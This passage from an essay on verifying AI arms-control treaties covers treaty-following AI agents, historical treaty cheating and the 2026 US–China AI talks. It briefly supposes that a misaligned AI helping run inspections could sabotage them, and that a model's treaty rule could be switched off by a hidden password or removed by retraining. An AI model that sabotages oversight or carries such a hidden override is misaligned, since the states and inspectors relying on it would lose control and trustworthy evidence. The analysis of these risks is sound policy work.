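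Catching an AI that is already out of control looks harder. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that countries could not verify an agreement to detect and respond to AI emergencies, and said only "maybe" to whether they could after five years of serious effort.

### AIs built to obey the treaty

If a state's own AIs refused to break a treaty, rivals would have less need to inspect its offices. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that follow their owner's instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. If a Norvian general asked such an agent for help with a forbidden training run, it would refuse, and no foreigner would have to read the general's files. Consensus-1 is an extreme form of this idea.

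The agents would have to interpret the treaty. The proposal considers having them apply the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or writing special rules and setting up a tribunal for disputes. It would also make the state legally responsible for what its agents did. Defense Llama, a military model, is a modest precedent. Its maker, Scale AI, advertises that the training data includes the laws of war, but training a model on a law doesn't guarantee that the model will obey it.

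Here the AI's owner is the party likely to cheat. To satisfy its rival, Norvia would have to let inspectors re-run parts of the training, check that the process had included the rule, and confirm that the agents in use had the same weights as the trained model. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a guarantee would take "1–100? years" to develop. The low end is for models like those that existed when they wrote, and the high end is for advanced AI, since people may not know how to set its goals.

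Norvia could add a password that switched the rule off, or retrain the model to remove it. Most research on preventing such removal assumes an attacker with less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, but a state might be willing to use more than 100%. If the original training took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, Norvia's 10,000 hidden chips could perform 1% of that in under three days.

An agent would also need to accept genuine amendments to the treaty and reject forged ones, and in AI 2040 the list of banned methods could change after any phone call between presidents. Mistakes would be especially dangerous if the agent also enforced the treaty, as in Tom Davidson's suggestion that AI systems bomb a cheater's data centres. Norvia could also give the forbidden work to an AI without the rule, so its rival would still have to find out which models Norvia was running.

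### Hiding against finding

AI will help cheats as well as inspectors. Allison and Herzog model this contest for nuclear weapons with an index equal to the ability to hide a secret programme minus the ability to detect one. They set hiding at 20 today and detection at 50, which gives −30, a clear lead for the inspectors. The numbers are only illustrative, and how they change matters more than their exact values.

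The two researchers expect tools for hiding to improve steadily, because companies have commercial reasons to keep improving general-purpose AI. Detection tends to improve in jumps after a crisis. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency gained broader inspection powers only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. Promising software can also sit unused for years while officials argue over testing, secrecy and sovereignty.

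A calculation shows how much those delays could matter. Suppose the ability to hide rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100, passing 50 after four years and 80 after eight. If detection starts at 50 and jumps 25 points every five years, hiding is ahead of detection for 3.8 of the first ten years. If detection instead jumps 15 points every three years, the same average pace, hiding is ahead for only 1.2 years.

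Scher and Thiergart give a starker warning. Security experts define the most dangerous attackers as states that can commit about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion to a single years-long operation. With AI as capable as human experts, a state might use 100,000 AIs in place of those people. Inspectors could use AI to strengthen their own methods, but monitoring hardware takes a long time to replace, and even cryptography that everyone trusts might fail. A misaligned AI that helped run the inspections might sabotage them. Scher and Thiergart think that trying now to design methods that would withstand superintelligence is probably futile.

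AI could forge a year of convincing work logs, but it can't make half a million chips run without electricity or cooling. Inspectors should therefore expect logs and messages to lose value as evidence sooner than power readings and chip counts.

The mock treaties that the Institute for Progress wants to stage could show whether inspectors or cheaters are gaining an advantage as AI improves. Organisers could repeat the contest with each new generation of AI and record how many cheating attempts the inspectors caught. They would need many attempts per generation, because a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 65% could easily be chance with 20 attempts, but probably not with 100.

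They should also run some rounds in which the cheaters have a newer model than the inspectors, because a government's secret laboratory might well have one. If cheating became much easier only in those rounds, the treaty would have to guarantee inspectors access to the best models, including unreleased ones.

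## Arms-control cheating and the US–China talks of 2026

Real arms-control agreements provide a longer record of cheating than any mock treaty could. Five of them are similar enough to the scenarios' deals to test the writers' assumptions about how governments cheat, how others find out and what happens next.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975 with no provision for inspections. A country with a complaint could take it to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government had already set up a civilian front organisation, Biopreparat, to develop the weapons it was promising to give up.

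The first strong clue came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the argument went on for more than a decade. In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

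Britain and the United States raised Pasechnik's account with Moscow privately, partly to protect other negotiations. Russia agreed to visits in 1992, but these lapsed within a few years. Foreigners never got into the main military laboratories, and Russia faced no formal penalty.

This case should lower expectations that whistleblowers will expose cheating. Biopreparat eventually employed about 30,000 people. If it averaged 20,000 between 1975 and 1989, it produced one important defector in 280,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret AI project with 300 staff would produce one such defector about every 900 years. Soviet scientists could rarely travel, and modern projects probably leak more easily, but the Soviet rate is far below the 1% chance per person assumed earlier for Norvia's staff.

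### Iraq's undeclared nuclear work

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited its Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year to check the reactor fuel Iraq had declared, and found it all there. From the early 1980s, Iraq also worked on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not enter.

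After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. That June they photographed trucks carrying away equipment for separating uranium, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July, about ten years after it began. Inspectors learned only in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, that Iraq had started a crash effort in 1990 to turn its declared reactor fuel into a bomb within months. Norvia would be doing much the same if it switched River to a forbidden training run between two inspections.

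Inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme, and sanctions continued for years. But because Iraq had fooled inspectors once, governments later gave little weight to clean inspection results. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear work. The United States and Britain invaded that month anyway, and their search afterwards found that the programme had ended in 1991.

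### The missile that passed each test

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, while inspectors from the other side watched. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, but the ban continued.

American intelligence believes that Russia began testing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, around 2008. By its account, Russia first fired the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the INF Treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired it from a mobile launcher, but to less than 500 km. Each kind of test could look lawful by itself. An AI developer could similarly test the parts of a banned training method in separate, permitted runs.

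The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. Russia replied that the missile's range was only 480 km. It also made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's commission for such disputes met but did not resolve them. All of NATO endorsed the American finding only in December 2018, after Russia had deployed the missile.

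The United States gave the required six months' notice and left the INF Treaty in August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia could keep its missile, and both countries were free to build more.

### New START and the loss of inspections

New START took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the host told inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. If one missile in 20 had carried an extra warhead, ten random checks in a year would have had a 40% chance of finding one. The two countries also exchanged data twice a year and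 sent each other more than 25,000 notifications in total.

No large secret violation came to light. Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions made it hard for its own inspectors to reach American bases. The United States declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023. A month later Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits, and the United States then withheld its own data. American officials, who could no longer send inspectors to count warheads, later said that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during part of 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

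### The Iran deal

Under the 2015 deal, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, compared with about 90% for weapons, and keep no more than 300 kg. The limits were meant to lengthen the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to a year. Inspectors monitored the enrichment plants and the factories that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Monitoring those factories is the closest real parallel to tracking AI chips from the factory. If Iran disputed a request to visit an undeclared site, settling the matter could take up to 24 days.

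The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump still left the deal in May 2018, objecting that the limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then broke them one at a time, announcing what it was doing. By early 2023, an American official said Iran could make enough material for a bomb in about 12 days.

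The deal had also left older questions open. In 2019 inspectors found traces of uranium at an undeclared warehouse in Iran, probably from work that had largely ended in the early 2000s. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. By September 2026, a US war with Iran had greatly reduced shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

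### What the scenarios leave out

| Violation | Began | Strong evidence | Delay | Main source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1989 | 14 years | A defector |
| Iraqi enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991 | About 10 years | Post-war inspections and a defector |
| Russian 9M729 missile | About 2008 | 2013–14 | 5–6 years | American intelligence |
| Russia's refusal of New START inspections | 2022 | 2022 | None | Russia itself |
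| Iran's breach of the 2015 limits | 2019 | 2019 | None | Iran, then inspectors |

Routine inspections uncovered none of the three secret violations. They probably limited cheating at declared sites, but that effect is harder to see in the record because it consists of violations that countries never attempted.

By the square-root rule applied earlier, the project under the dam in *AI 2040* needs about 14 years. Discovery as slow as in Iraq would still come in time, but a delay as long as the Soviet one would last until the project finished. A project with the median 1.5 million chips needs only about eight years, so even the Iraqi delay would be too long. A breakout using declared chips could take days or weeks by the 2030s, so all three delays would be far too long.

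Scenarios also tend to move quickly from detection to response. In the Soviet and INF cases, governments spent years arguing over evidence they already had. The accused country offered an innocent explanation, and some informed people believed it. *AI 2040* depicts presidents quarrelling over a training method, but its threat to destroy computers works best when both governments agree that a violation has happened. Russia never agreed that the 9M729 was a violation. A Chinese government accused of a forbidden training run could say that the run was smaller than the Americans thought, and then complain about an American data centre.

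A country may also leave a treaty lawfully. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, using a clause that requires three months' notice, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Other governments still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid. The United States lawfully left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The draft halt treaty requires a departing country to give up its large computing clusters. Without such a rule, Norvia could build chips legally for years, give notice, and then use them. AI 2027 has no similar rule, since Consensus-1 is built so that nobody can leave.

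Punishment for cheating was uneven. Iraq faced sanctions and war, but other countries had more to lose by confronting the Soviet Union and Russia, which had nuclear weapons. The same would be true of the United States and China, the two main members of an AI treaty.

### Which nuclear tools carry over

Krawec examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses and looks for an AI equivalent of each. The IAEA's tools draw on a country's own reports, inspectors' findings, and outside sources such as news, trade data and tips from foreign governments. Analysts compare these three kinds of information, usually about once a year. In Iraq before 1991, the country's reports matched the inspectors' findings perfectly, so only outside information could have exposed its secret nuclear work.

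Krawec considers a database of public information the most feasible tool for AI. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific papers, photographs and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. An AI version could track patents, research collaborations and chip shipments, and independent researchers could build it without government permission. It would probably be better at spotting an unexplained burst of construction than a quiet change in how River's chips were used.

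Krawec gives voluntary reports a middling rating. Some countries send the IAEA more trade data than required, or report more often. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, and could add incident reports or the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. Voluntary reporting would build habits that could later help a treaty work, but a government hiding a project would leave it out of its reports.

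A full inventory of hardware gets a low rating because no international body has the power to demand one. A treaty could create that body, so the rating describes present conditions better than it describes the scenarios. The arithmetic would be the same as for uranium:

opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock = amount missing.

If River began the year with 100,000 chips, received 8,000 and scrapped 3,000, inspectors should count 105,000. A count of 104,200 would leave 800 unaccounted for. This method works better for chips than for nuclear material, because chips come in whole units with serial numbers, while a plant that processes tonnes of uranium powder can never measure it exactly.

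But the IAEA also knows how much missing material matters. For decades it has used 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the rough amount needed for one bomb. The equivalent number of missing chips would fall every year as algorithms improved, as the halt treaty's limits would have to. Inspectors would therefore need increasingly precise counts to provide the same assurance.

AI verification also has no good equivalent of chemical traces. Inspectors found uranium at the Iranian warehouse after Iran had cleared it out. Norvia could remove its chips from a building without leaving any residue. The cooling pipes and a large power connection might remain, but a factory could use those too.

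### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

None of the AI agreements that the two governments announced in 2026 limits what either may build. The published terms also do not provide for inspections or exchanging data on chips, data centres or training runs.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation at a summit in May, and talks planned for September were to be the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results. The seventh item sets up an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.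 The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The two governments' texts give the dialogue different names. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list calls it AI. The White House did not define what counts as an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which would presumably rule out an international inspectorate.

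By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche, whom the article cites, worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The channel could help prevent that, but it depends on each country honestly reporting its own failures. In 1979, Moscow would probably have used such a channel to blame the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on tainted meat instead of admitting a leak from a military facility.

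Governments can also refuse to take a call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. But a modest channel can take on more uses over time. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks, and those centres later carried the notifications required by the INF Treaty and New START. An AI channel could one day carry declarations about data centres, but governments would have to negotiate them first.

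The closest thing to technical exchange came in a speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". They would share methods without having to reveal their models or test results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information.

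Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "we didn't get into the definition". Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

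The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination to ensure that AI always stays under human control, but the article doesn't mention a joint pledge on military decisions. Bessent may have described a private understanding, or he may have heard a firmer promise than Xi meant to make. Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a wider pledge would be real progress.

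Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the pledge would work. The pledge would be very hard to verify. An officer who approved 1,000 AI-selected targets in an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each. A human would be involved, but a rival couldn't tell from outside whether the officer had made any real decision. Even an inspector who saw the software couldn't be sure that the approval step would stay in place during a war.

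The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Would China sign in order to cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that China would cheat on an AI treaty. American companies would largely obey it because courts would enforce it, they say, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. In their view, China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it caught up. They compare such cheating to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other countries knew about and failed to punish, and to Soviet cheating during the Cold War. They also point out that a country that obeys a ban learns less about the banned weapon than one that cheats. They recommend that the United States deny China chips,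 software and expertise instead.

The legal systems do differ, since an American company ordered to break a treaty could sue and its staff could go to the press with much less fear. The biological case also supports the point about lost knowledge, because the United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969 and so had less experience for judging Soviet activity. But the evidence about Beijing's intentions consists mainly of analogies and complaints about trade agreements. The Soviet record is also more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg suggest, because Moscow destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty while Americans watched. China accepts IAEA inspections at some civilian nuclear plants and has hosted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although neither arrangement limits anything as valuable to it as advanced AI.

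Most of the argument therefore rests on their claim that meaningful verification is almost impossible against an adversary. The authors say Claude largely wrote the section that makes this claim. The section treats computing time as impossible to measure or limit, which is too pessimistic because inspectors can count chips, meter power and re-run samples of work. It is much more persuasive about model weights and about uses of AI that look identical from outside.

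Supporters of a deal reply that both countries could gain from limits they could check, even without trusting each other. Suppose each government values having no deal at 0 and a deal that both obey at 10. If one government cheats and isn't caught in time, it gains 30 and the other loses 30. If it is caught in time, it loses 5 and the other gains 5 from learning early about a dangerous project. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 30(1 − p) − 5p on average, which falls below 10 once p exceeds about 57%. Above that, a government that cares only about its own interests should comply.

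But if the United States were certain that China would cheat whatever the odds, it would need 5p − 30(1 − p) > 0, so p would have to exceed 86%. A deal that meets this standard is "trustless" in Scott Alexander's sense. Between 57% and 86%, the treaty is worth signing only if the rival is calculating rather than determined to cheat. Views about Beijing's character matter most in that range, and better inspection equipment would make them matter less.

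Denying China technology also requires verification. Dodge and Hochberg admit that current chip controls are poorly enforced, and smugglers have gotten chips past them. A treaty would at least give American auditors a right to carry out inspections in China. Beijing could make a similar case against Washington, which left the Iran deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept to the main limits. Bessent also says that American companies must keep their lead over China, so a Chinese official might reasonably doubt that the United States would stay in a deal that erased that lead.

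Local governments in China might cheat without Beijing's knowledge. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own inspection teams. A provincial government could do the same for an AI company that brought it jobs and prestige. If American inspectors found 5,000 undeclared chips in Guizhou, Xi might truthfully say he had not known about them, and Washington could not easily verify that.
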